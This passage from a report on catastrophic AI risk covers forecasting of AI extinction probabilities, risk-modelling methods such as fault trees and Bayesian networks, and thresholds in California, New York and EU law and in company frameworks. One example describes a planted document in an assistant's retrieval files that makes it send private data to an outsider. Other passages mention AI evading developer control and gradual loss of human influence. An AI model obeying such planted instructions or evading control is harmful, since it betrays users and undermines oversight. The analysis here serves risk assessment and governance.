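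The philosopher Vredenburgh likes the reversal because it makes people who are confident of survival explain their assumptions. But she objects that reaching one of the four safe outcomes might not be enough. Like Kasirzadeh, she worries that many AI systems, none of them necessarily extremely powerful, could slowly weaken society until it collapses. Technical barriers would not prevent that. If each of the four safe outcomes has a 30% chance, the risk of destruction is 24%. If the world with technical barriers still had a 10% chance of such a collapse, the total would rise to 27%. She also wants the model to count a future in which people survive with very low well-being.

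Vredenburgh's objection also affects the chance of a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to bring one about than careful reflection. Vredenburgh replies that a connected system can absorb shocks until it is close to breaking, as banks did while their reserves shrank before the 2008 financial crisis, so there may be no early accident to prompt a ban. Reflection may not lead to a ban either, because each decision to release a slightly better system adds very little risk. If 300 releases each added a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, none would look worth banning, but together they would carry a 26% risk. Regulators who apply the precautionary principle to one release at a time might therefore approve them all. A regulator who deliberately allowed an accident to win support for a ban would be using the accident's victims as a means to an end.

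### Small probabilities and response scales

The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the specialists. The organisers then gave the same people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

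This does not show that the lower figure is right. When the organisers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and used the examples to decide what number to give. The first question may have led people to answer too high, because anyone who answers in whole percentages cannot choose a number between zero and 1 in 100. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

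The format of a probability also affects its readers, who generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Odds therefore probably don't always make risks look smaller, and the examples in the tournament's survey may have mattered more than the format. As of Karger's interview in 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists. Both groups are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway, but an effect even a thousandth as large would still change their answers by a factor of 600.

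Readers can also misinterpret the answers to a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because one question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer, and readers could mistake the results for direct probabilities of the outcomes.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that this feedback is slow for existential risk, and that nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. Forecasts of extinction itself get almost no feedback, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened, and survival is consistent with nearly all of them. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely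 to be the right probability. If people are still here in 2100, that person should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence too, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 60% to an event with a true chance of 70% adds 0.01 to their average penalty. Someone who gives 0.1% to an event with a true chance of 1% adds only 0.00008, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Researchers would need thousands of resolved questions to show that a person's 0.1% forecasts come true about once in a thousand times.

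In addition, forecasting habits that score well on short-range questions may fail over a century. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat the simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would predict human survival every year and would be wrong only in the year of extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing correction. However, sceptics are equally unlikely to face one, so this explanation does not show which side is wrong.

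More skilled forecasters would still have no record of extinctions to learn from. That includes AI systems, which have probably matched superforecasters on a test of mostly short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Researchers can, however, test how they ask for forecasts. Karger proposes asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, to find out which question formats produce the most accurate answers. A format that works for these events might help people say what they really believe about AI, even if nobody can check whether that belief is correct.

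## Models that trace how AI could cause a catastrophe

A forecast estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe but doesn't show how it would happen or which safeguard would make it less likely. Carlsmith's six premises provide some of this information. Engineers who work on reactors and aircraft analyse accidents in much more detail. They break each one into small steps, estimate the chance of each step and combine the results. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to adapt this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to AI.

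### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes, while an event tree starts from an initial failure and works forwards to the possible outcomes. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply and needs a backup generator to keep the core cool. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The plant has two generators. Each can fail because it has no fuel (0.4%) or because it does not start (0.6%). Either cause is enough, so an engineer joins them in the fault tree with an OR gate, which gives each generator about a 1% chance of failing. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so the engineer joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies 1% by 1% to get 1 in 10,000.

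The event tree begins when the outside power supply fails, say with a 10% chance each year. Backup power then either works or fails, with a 0.0001 chance of failure. If it fails, the operators either restore power before the core overheats or run out of time, with even odds. The yearly chance of a damaged core by this path is therefore 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 1 in 200,000.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study showed that engineers could estimate the chance of a rare disaster from smaller events that they can observe. Regulators later built such methods into rules for other industries. In aviation, some safety rules require the chance of catastrophic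 failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

Multiplying the probabilities at the AND gate is valid only if the generators fail independently. If one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the chance of losing all backup power is about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can add the flood to the tree only if they think of it.

### Why AI fits the trees badly

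People can use a language model for almost anything, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Some failures are also hard to notice, because a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

AI systems are also hard to divide into parts that can be assessed separately. An engineer can assess a power grid by mapping its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that a neural network has no such parts with their own failure rates, despite years of research into how these networks work. Its behaviour also changes with further training, the tools it can access and the setting in which people use it. The researchers compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

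An AI system can cause an accident even when it works well. It might carry out a harmful request skilfully, or reach its goal by a route that its designers did not foresee. A fault tree that includes only broken parts would miss both cases. A system can also fail because of how its parts interact, even if every part works. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which such failures are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems.

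Testing supplies only some of the missing information. If testers cannot get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or they may have asked in the wrong way. Tests therefore show only the minimum a system can do, which is not enough for a safety engineer who needs to know the maximum.

One approach is to map how AI could cause harm without attaching numbers. Chin does this for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control over AI, and breaks each into a hazard, an event and a consequence. This can help identify where a safeguard might interrupt the sequence, but not whether that safeguard is worth more than another, which is why other researchers want probabilities.

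### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the logic of the trees but do without precise figures. An assessor works through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four groups: what it can do, what it knows about hazardous subjects, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and looks for harms that become possible. These include harms from doing a task too well and from doing it badly.

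The assessor then writes out each harm as a chain of events. In one example, somebody puts a document with hidden instructions into the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors estimate how likely each event is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for instance, that rate is partial evidence for one of these estimates.

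Finally, the assessor puts the outcome into one of six severity bands.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
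| 5, extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

The damage figures for levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 work out to $10 million per death. At that rate, level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the $40 billion is probably a mistake. The full table also has rows for unemployment, environmental damage, international conflict and social disorder.

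Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten. A fixed table turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Here are the results for the two highest severity levels.

| Likelihood level | Chance during the period assessed | Risk level at severity 5 | Risk level at severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 7 | 8 |
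| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 4 | 6 |

Likelihood level 0 is for chances below one in a trillion, such as the chance of building a perpetual motion machine. No level covers chances between one in a trillion and one in 100 million, such as one in a billion.

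The severity table has no row for permanence. Two cases used earlier to compare classification schemes, the pandemic that kills 830 million people and the extinction of all 8.3 billion, both get severity 6. Wisakanto and colleagues set the limits between bands by multiplying Fibonacci numbers, and the same formula would put the top of the sixth band at 117 billion deaths, so the band in effect has no upper limit. The examples do include permanent losses, such as a system that "robustly" disempowers humanity, which is at severity 6. But a permanent loss of control scores no higher than a world war from which people recover, and either gets risk level 9 if its probability is at least 1 in 100.

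Broad bands suit a subject with so little data, and they make some disputes less important. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which would get a risk level of 9. The superforecasters' 0.38% would get 8. An official could use either level to judge whether the danger is serious, but the bands are too broad to help decide whether to spend eight times as much.

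The output is a report card that gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that minor scenarios would not dilute the worst one. But the maximum doesn't reflect how many bad scenarios there are. Suppose there are 100 independent routes to a disaster of severity 6, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. Each route gets a risk level of 8, so the system does too. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens is about 5%, which would warrant a risk level of 9.

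When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method keeps the highest estimate, which pushes the result in the other direction. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams may get different answers, and that people struggle to tell one very small probability from another. They published the method as a spreadsheet that was still in early user testing. The method's most dependable product may be the written record of assumptions, because a critic can dispute a particular link in a chain without arguing about the total.

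### Scenario-based estimation

Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett, Chloé Touzet and others described a more quantitative method in three related papers in 2025. According to a summary by Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, analysts choose a small set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone attempts the attack, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much harm a successful attempt does.

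They do this twice, first for a world without AI assistance, using historical data, and then for a world with it. An invented example shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage from each success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

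The expected damage triples even though none of the three inputs doubles. Someone who looked only at the success rate would miss most of the increase.

The figures for AI come partly from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Specialists estimate how a given test score would change each input, and they give each answer as a range because they are unsure. A computer then picks a value from every range at random, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI raised the estimated risk for every type they modelled, though the reasons varied.

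The weakest step is predicting real attacks from test scores. A benchmark can show that a model has an ability, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals would use it or how their targets would respond. Experts have to estimate this, and few people understand both AI and the relevant field. The researchers have therefore also tried using language models as experts. The models are cheap to query and often give coherent answers, but nobody has shown that the answers are accurate, and using AI to assess the dangers of AI is somewhat circular.

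Comparisons with a world without AI will also get harder, because as attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer recent attacks without it. Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so their total risk estimate is better understood as a minimum. It can help a company decide which defence to buy first, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

### When the steps are not independent

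Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one step of a task is often good at the others too. Assuming independence can change a risk model's result enormously.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of some shared cause, such as an AI system that is much more capable than anyone expected, and that it raises every step to 50%. Without it, each step stays at 10%. The chance of all five is then

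*0.1 × 0.5^5 + 0.9 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0031*

or about 3 in 1,000, roughly 300 times higher.

Part of the increase comes from each step now having a higher overall chance of success, 14%. But if the five steps were independent, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only about 1 in 19,000. Nearly all of the rest of the increase comes from the steps tending to succeed together.

| Step | Chance if the steps are independent | Chance with a shared cause, if all earlier steps succeeded |
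|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 39% |
| 4 | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 10% | 49% |

Each success makes it more likely that the shared cause is present, which makes the next success more likely. By the fifth step, the cause is almost certainly present. An expert who considers that step on its own may be correct to say 10%, but the calculation needs the probability that it succeeds given that the earlier steps did, which is higher. Carlsmith tried to avoid this error by assuming at each step that the earlier premises were true.

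Dependence can also lower the result. If the first success alerted defenders and cut the chance of each of the four later steps to 5%, the chance of all five would fall to about 1 in 1.6 million. A long chain of small probabilities is therefore not reassuring until someone has examined what the steps have in common, though the true figure is not necessarily higher than the calculated one.

Modelling these connections between inputs takes a lot of work because each one needs its own estimate. The number of pairs that might be related rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Poor estimates can also add more uncertainty than they remove. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to keep models small.

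### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

A Bayesian network includes the shared cause in the model. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the five-step example, "unexpectedly capable system" would be a node with arrows to all five steps.

People can also use the network to update their estimates as evidence comes in. If they learn that the first step has succeeded, they should raise the probability of the shared cause from 10% to 36%, which changes the probabilities of the remaining steps. They could update on a new test result or a reported incident in the same way.

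In an earlier paper from 2026, Jackson, Raman and four other researchers proposed using such networks to decide when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. The networks combine expert judgements with any available data on attackers, AI capabilities and defences to estimate the probability that the risk exceeds a preset limit. A high enough probability would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The networks include defences as nodes, so a regulator could see how much a new safeguard would change the result.

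The tables grow very quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a node with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities with little data to guide them. The standard form of the network also has no loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

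The result is also hard to use as a trigger. If the limit is a 1% chance of disaster and reasonable inputs give anything from 0.3% to 3%, the choice of inputs decides whether a company has to stop. The company and its critics would both know this, so each would have a reason to choose experts whose estimates suit them. A network shows which inputs were chosen, which makes it better than an unexplained verdict, but people still have to choose them.

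### Dark Speculation

Calculations can't include disasters that nobody has thought of, so *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ongoing process for imagining possible disasters and pricing them. The process is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

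One scheme sorts disasters into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined, and those known only to God. An agency writes a detailed story about a disaster that has not happened, which moves it from the third group to the second. Separate insurance underwriters then estimate how often it would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds the estimates to its running total, publishes the story and starts again.

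A federal terrorism insurance programme in the US is a partial precedent for pricing AI disasters. It requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks devised by officials. These estimates mainly cover how large the losses would be. Underwriters pricing AI disasters would also have to estimate how likely the disasters were, which is usually harder.

In the mathematical model, each type of disaster strikes at random at a steady average rate. If type *k* happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, then

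*expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …*

Suppose a familiar kind of accident happens once every five years and costs $10 billion, while an imagined disaster would happen once every 1,000 years and cost $5 trillion. Their expected costs are $2 billion and $5 billion a year. An analyst who relied on history alone would estimate a total of $2 billion a year instead of $7 billion. If the analyst had a 20% chance of thinking of the imagined disaster without help, they would miss it 80% of the time, and the estimate would be too low by an average of $4 billion a year.

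Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write the stories from the underwriters who price them, so that a frightening story does not automatically get a high price. This should restrain exaggeration as well as complacency. It works only if the underwriters have some basis for scepticism, and an insurer who has never seen a claim of this kind may have none. The model includes errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, on the assumption that they cancel out on average. If underwriters always guessed too high, adding more stories would make the total less accurate.

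Adding the stories together can also count the same danger twice. A story with an exact date and place has almost no chance of happening as written, so underwriters have to price a whole class of similar events, and two stories may belong to the same class. The model also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues admit that real ones may cluster or trigger one another. They add that publishing the stories could give criminals new ideas or show a hostile AI which moves people are watching for.

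They have proposed the process but not carried it out. Their rule is to stop when the next story is no longer worth producing, but nobody can know a story's value before it exists.

### Checking a model before the disaster

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Validation was among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

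The participants suggested several partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer. If doubling an input barely changes the result, an error in it matters little, but if a small change reverses the conclusion, nobody should rely on a single figure. Analysts can also test parts of a model separately. Some developers already run trials that measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI system's help, and modellers could compare those results with their assumed values. Such a trial can correct the estimate for one step, but it cannot show that the model includes every important step.

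Another proposal was to build several models and compare them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but agree on which of three safeguards helps most, and that agreement could be enough to act on. It means less if the models share assumptions, as with the safety arguments for particle colliders. Shared assumptions are a real risk in such a small field, where the same researchers often work on several of the models.

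The specialists disagreed about how often to update a model, but generally thought that a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack should prompt a revision, even if none is scheduled. Many doubted that more detail would help while the data are so poor, because a complicated model can give a false impression of accuracy. They also wanted the organisations that audit a risk model to be independent of those that helped to build it.

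Jackson and colleagues limited their paper mainly to misuse, the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and covered only part of the risk that people lose control of AI. Misuse is more manageable to model because cybersecurity has incident records and a widely used catalogue of the steps in an attack, while loss of control has no comparable catalogue and no historical cases. But many of the permanent outcomes that worry philosophers involve a loss of control, so the models are most developed for dangers from which humanity would usually recover.

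### Where extinction and permanence come in

The units in which a model reports its results limit what it can represent.

| Approach | Main result | Treatment of extinction | Treatment of a permanent loss with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk level from 0 to 9 | Same severity band as any disaster with over 500 million deaths | Appears in examples, with no scale of its own |
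| Scenario-based estimation | Expected damage per year | Needs a scenario of its own and a price | Counts only as damage |
| Bayesian threshold model | Chance of crossing a chosen limit | Depends on how people define the limit | Depends on how people define the limit |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Expected loss per year | Counts as a very large loss | Counts only if it begins with a sudden event |

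Expected damage per year is an awkward measure for something that can happen only once. In the model by Carpenter and colleagues, disasters continue as usual after each one, but after extinction there would be no next disaster and no economy in which to measure the damage. They also assume that the average loss from a disaster is finite, which rules out the fattest tails, and that the decision-maker is neutral about risk. Both assumptions are reasonable for insurers, but they presuppose answers to much of what Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about.

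Their process also deliberately leaves out slow changes, so it would miss gradual disempowerment, in which no single event triggers a claim. Chin does map a gradual loss of control, but without probabilities. Chin also mentions two earlier lists of features of AI harms that include reversibility, but none of the seven features Chin uses to describe each risk covers it.

The simplest repair would be to put a model's chance of catastrophe into the formula by Sienicki and Sienicki, which allows for recovery. Dependence makes even this risky. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI leaves society badly weakened, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. In a weakened society, the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the recovery probability is 60%. Otherwise the figures are 1% and 95%. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then

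*0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.44%*

Using the averages, a 1.8% chance of catastrophe and an 88% chance of recovery, would give about a 0.22% chance of catastrophe without recovery, half the correct figure. A Bayesian network could avoid this error with one node for the state of society and arrows from it to both catastrophe and recovery. Estimating the network's recovery probabilities would be much harder, because there is no data from a worldwide collapse.

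## Limits on catastrophic AI risk in law and company policy

Even with an estimate of a risk, officials and companies must decide how much risk is too much. They use risk thresholds, which are levels of risk, harm or capability at which somebody must act or stop. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as 50 deaths, that determines which outcomes a rule covers. A probability threshold limits how likely an outcome may be. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards once an AI system has it.

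Older industries often set risk limits that combine an amount of harm with a probability. AI laws mostly specify the harm but not the probability, while AI companies mostly base their limits on what their models can do.

### Probability limits in aviation and nuclear power

For large passenger aircraft, aviation regulators in America and Europe set lower probability limits on faults that would have worse effects.

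| Effect of the fault | Highest tolerable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The bottom figure, one in a billion per flight hour, came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 faults that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each fault, not to the whole aircraft.

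The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. For somebody living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Engineers check designs against simpler benchmarks: a yearly chance per reactor of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. A plant that misses one of these targets does not automatically have to close.

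Some limits depend on the number of deaths. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants divides the tolerable probability by 100 whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. This is stricter than dividing it by ten, which would keep expected deaths constant.

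Neither country designed its rule for global catastrophes, but extending the rules shows what they would imply. The next table starts with the British figure and shows it lowered in both ways.

| Deaths | Yearly limit if expected deaths stay constant | Yearly limit if it falls as in the Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
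| 8.3 billion | 1 in 830 billion | About 1 in 10^20 |

The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 40 million times the more lenient limit. Even the 1 in 30 million that members of the public gave after seeing examples of rare events is about 350 times that limit. Holding AI to the standards of a chemical plant would therefore mean stopping its development if nearly any published estimate is right. Critics could reply that advanced AI might bring far larger benefits than a chemical plant, or that the estimates are worthless.

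Numerical limits also depend on honest calculations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted despite formal procedures.

### California and New York

California enacted its law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text, in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a large amount of harm in a single incident. To count, the incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of the following:

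- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

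California's definition doesn't specify a probability. If a developer found a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 60 people, the risk would exceed the British limit, but the developer could not tell from California's text whether it was "material". Developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced the law's original term for the harm it covered with California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared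 with 15 days in California.

The threshold of 50 people is 200,000 times lower than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested for a global catastrophe. A low threshold is useful because small disasters can give warning of larger ones. But neither state's definition refers to permanence, and the same duties apply to a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of human extinction. The definitions themselves therefore give developers no reason to take more care over extinction.

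### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely and could significantly affect the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no threshold in deaths or money for these models.

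The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Computing power is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. In a statement published with it, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years.

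Irreversibility is not part of the definition of systemic risk, but it appears in two other places, one of which is the rules on reporting incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies two days to report that a model has contributed to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

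Irreversibility also appears in an appendix on the nature of systemic risks. The appendix lists three essential characteristics: the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" is one of six contributing characteristics, which also include speed and the ability to set off other risks. Irreversibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" covers changes that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", such as an expensive clean-up, as well as changes that nobody could ever undo, such as human extinction.

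Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". They must use "state of the art" methods, although Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these and that experts disagree on what they are.

The signatories also decide what level of risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, they must define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or safeguards fail. If they find the risk unacceptable, they may not proceed until they have reduced it. This commitment is stronger than California's reporting duties, but companies still have considerable freedom to choose the standard they are judged by.

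### A recoverable disaster and a permanent loss

Two hypothetical cases show what the definitions leave out. In the first, an unsupervised AI agent attacks a region's hospitals. Sixty people die and repairs cost $2 billion, but a year later the hospitals work as well as before. In the second, governments and companies gradually hand decisions to AI until people can no longer change any important policy. Nobody dies, no property is destroyed, and each system does what its owner asked. This second case is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

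| Rule | Hospital attack | Permanent loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Covered | Not covered |
| EU definition of systemic risk | Covered if specific to the most advanced models | Probably covered on the same condition |
| EU code's list of specified risks | Covered as a cyberattack | Doubtful |

The loss of influence meets no part of the American definition, because there is no single incident, nobody is hurt, and the systems do none of the three listed things. If instead one AI system escaped its developer and took permanent control without violence, that would meet the condition about evading control, but it would still count only if people were seriously injured or lost more than $1 billion of property. California and New York also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a federal government that used AI to entrench itself by lawful means would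 fall outside the definition, however great the harm.

The European definition is broad enough to cover a loss in which nobody dies, because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code also lists concentration of power and risks to democratic processes as examples that companies should consider. However, the "loss of control" risk it specifies concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the example, every owner might still be able to switch off their own system, but a company or country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Because the specified risk does not clearly cover this situation, signatories would have to identify the danger themselves. Even then, the code does not require a stricter limit for a permanent loss than for a reversible one.

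State lawmakers had practical reasons for a narrower definition. A court can count deaths and property losses, while people may disagree for decades about whether they have lost their influence over society. But this definition leaves out some of the outcomes that make AI an existential risk.

### Capability thresholds in company policy

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published safety frameworks. A typical framework names a danger, describes the capability that would make it serious, and lists the stronger safeguards the company will apply if a model has that capability, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, restricting access or pausing deployment.

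OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a harm threshold, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. To become a tracked category, a danger must meet several conditions, including that its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". This condition addresses permanence more directly than the American state laws do. But a sudden disaster can meet it even if people could recover, and a loss of human influence that killed or injured no one might not cause enough economic damage to count as severe.

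The main argument for capability thresholds is that testers can check them before anyone is hurt. An experiment can test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The probability that somebody will use the model to start a pandemic also depends on how many people want to, what else they need and who might stop them. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call probability limits more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using probability limits to choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

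Jackson and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of its size. Suppose one user in a million would try to build a weapon, and a model gives each of them a 1% chance of success. With 100 million users, about 100 attempts and one success would be expected. If the company gave access to only 10,000 people, with the same proportion of attackers, the expected number of successes would be 0.0001. The model has reached the same capability threshold in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of 10,000.

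Vague thresholds are also hard to enforce. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but leaves undefined how much help is meaningful. Tests can become too easy as well. Once models get nearly full marks, their scores no longer show further gains in ability.

Companies can also revise their own thresholds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists updated thresholds in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a badly set threshold is sensible, but outsiders need to know whether the company changed it because it had learned something or because a model was about to cross it.

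### The Compton constant and explicit probability limits

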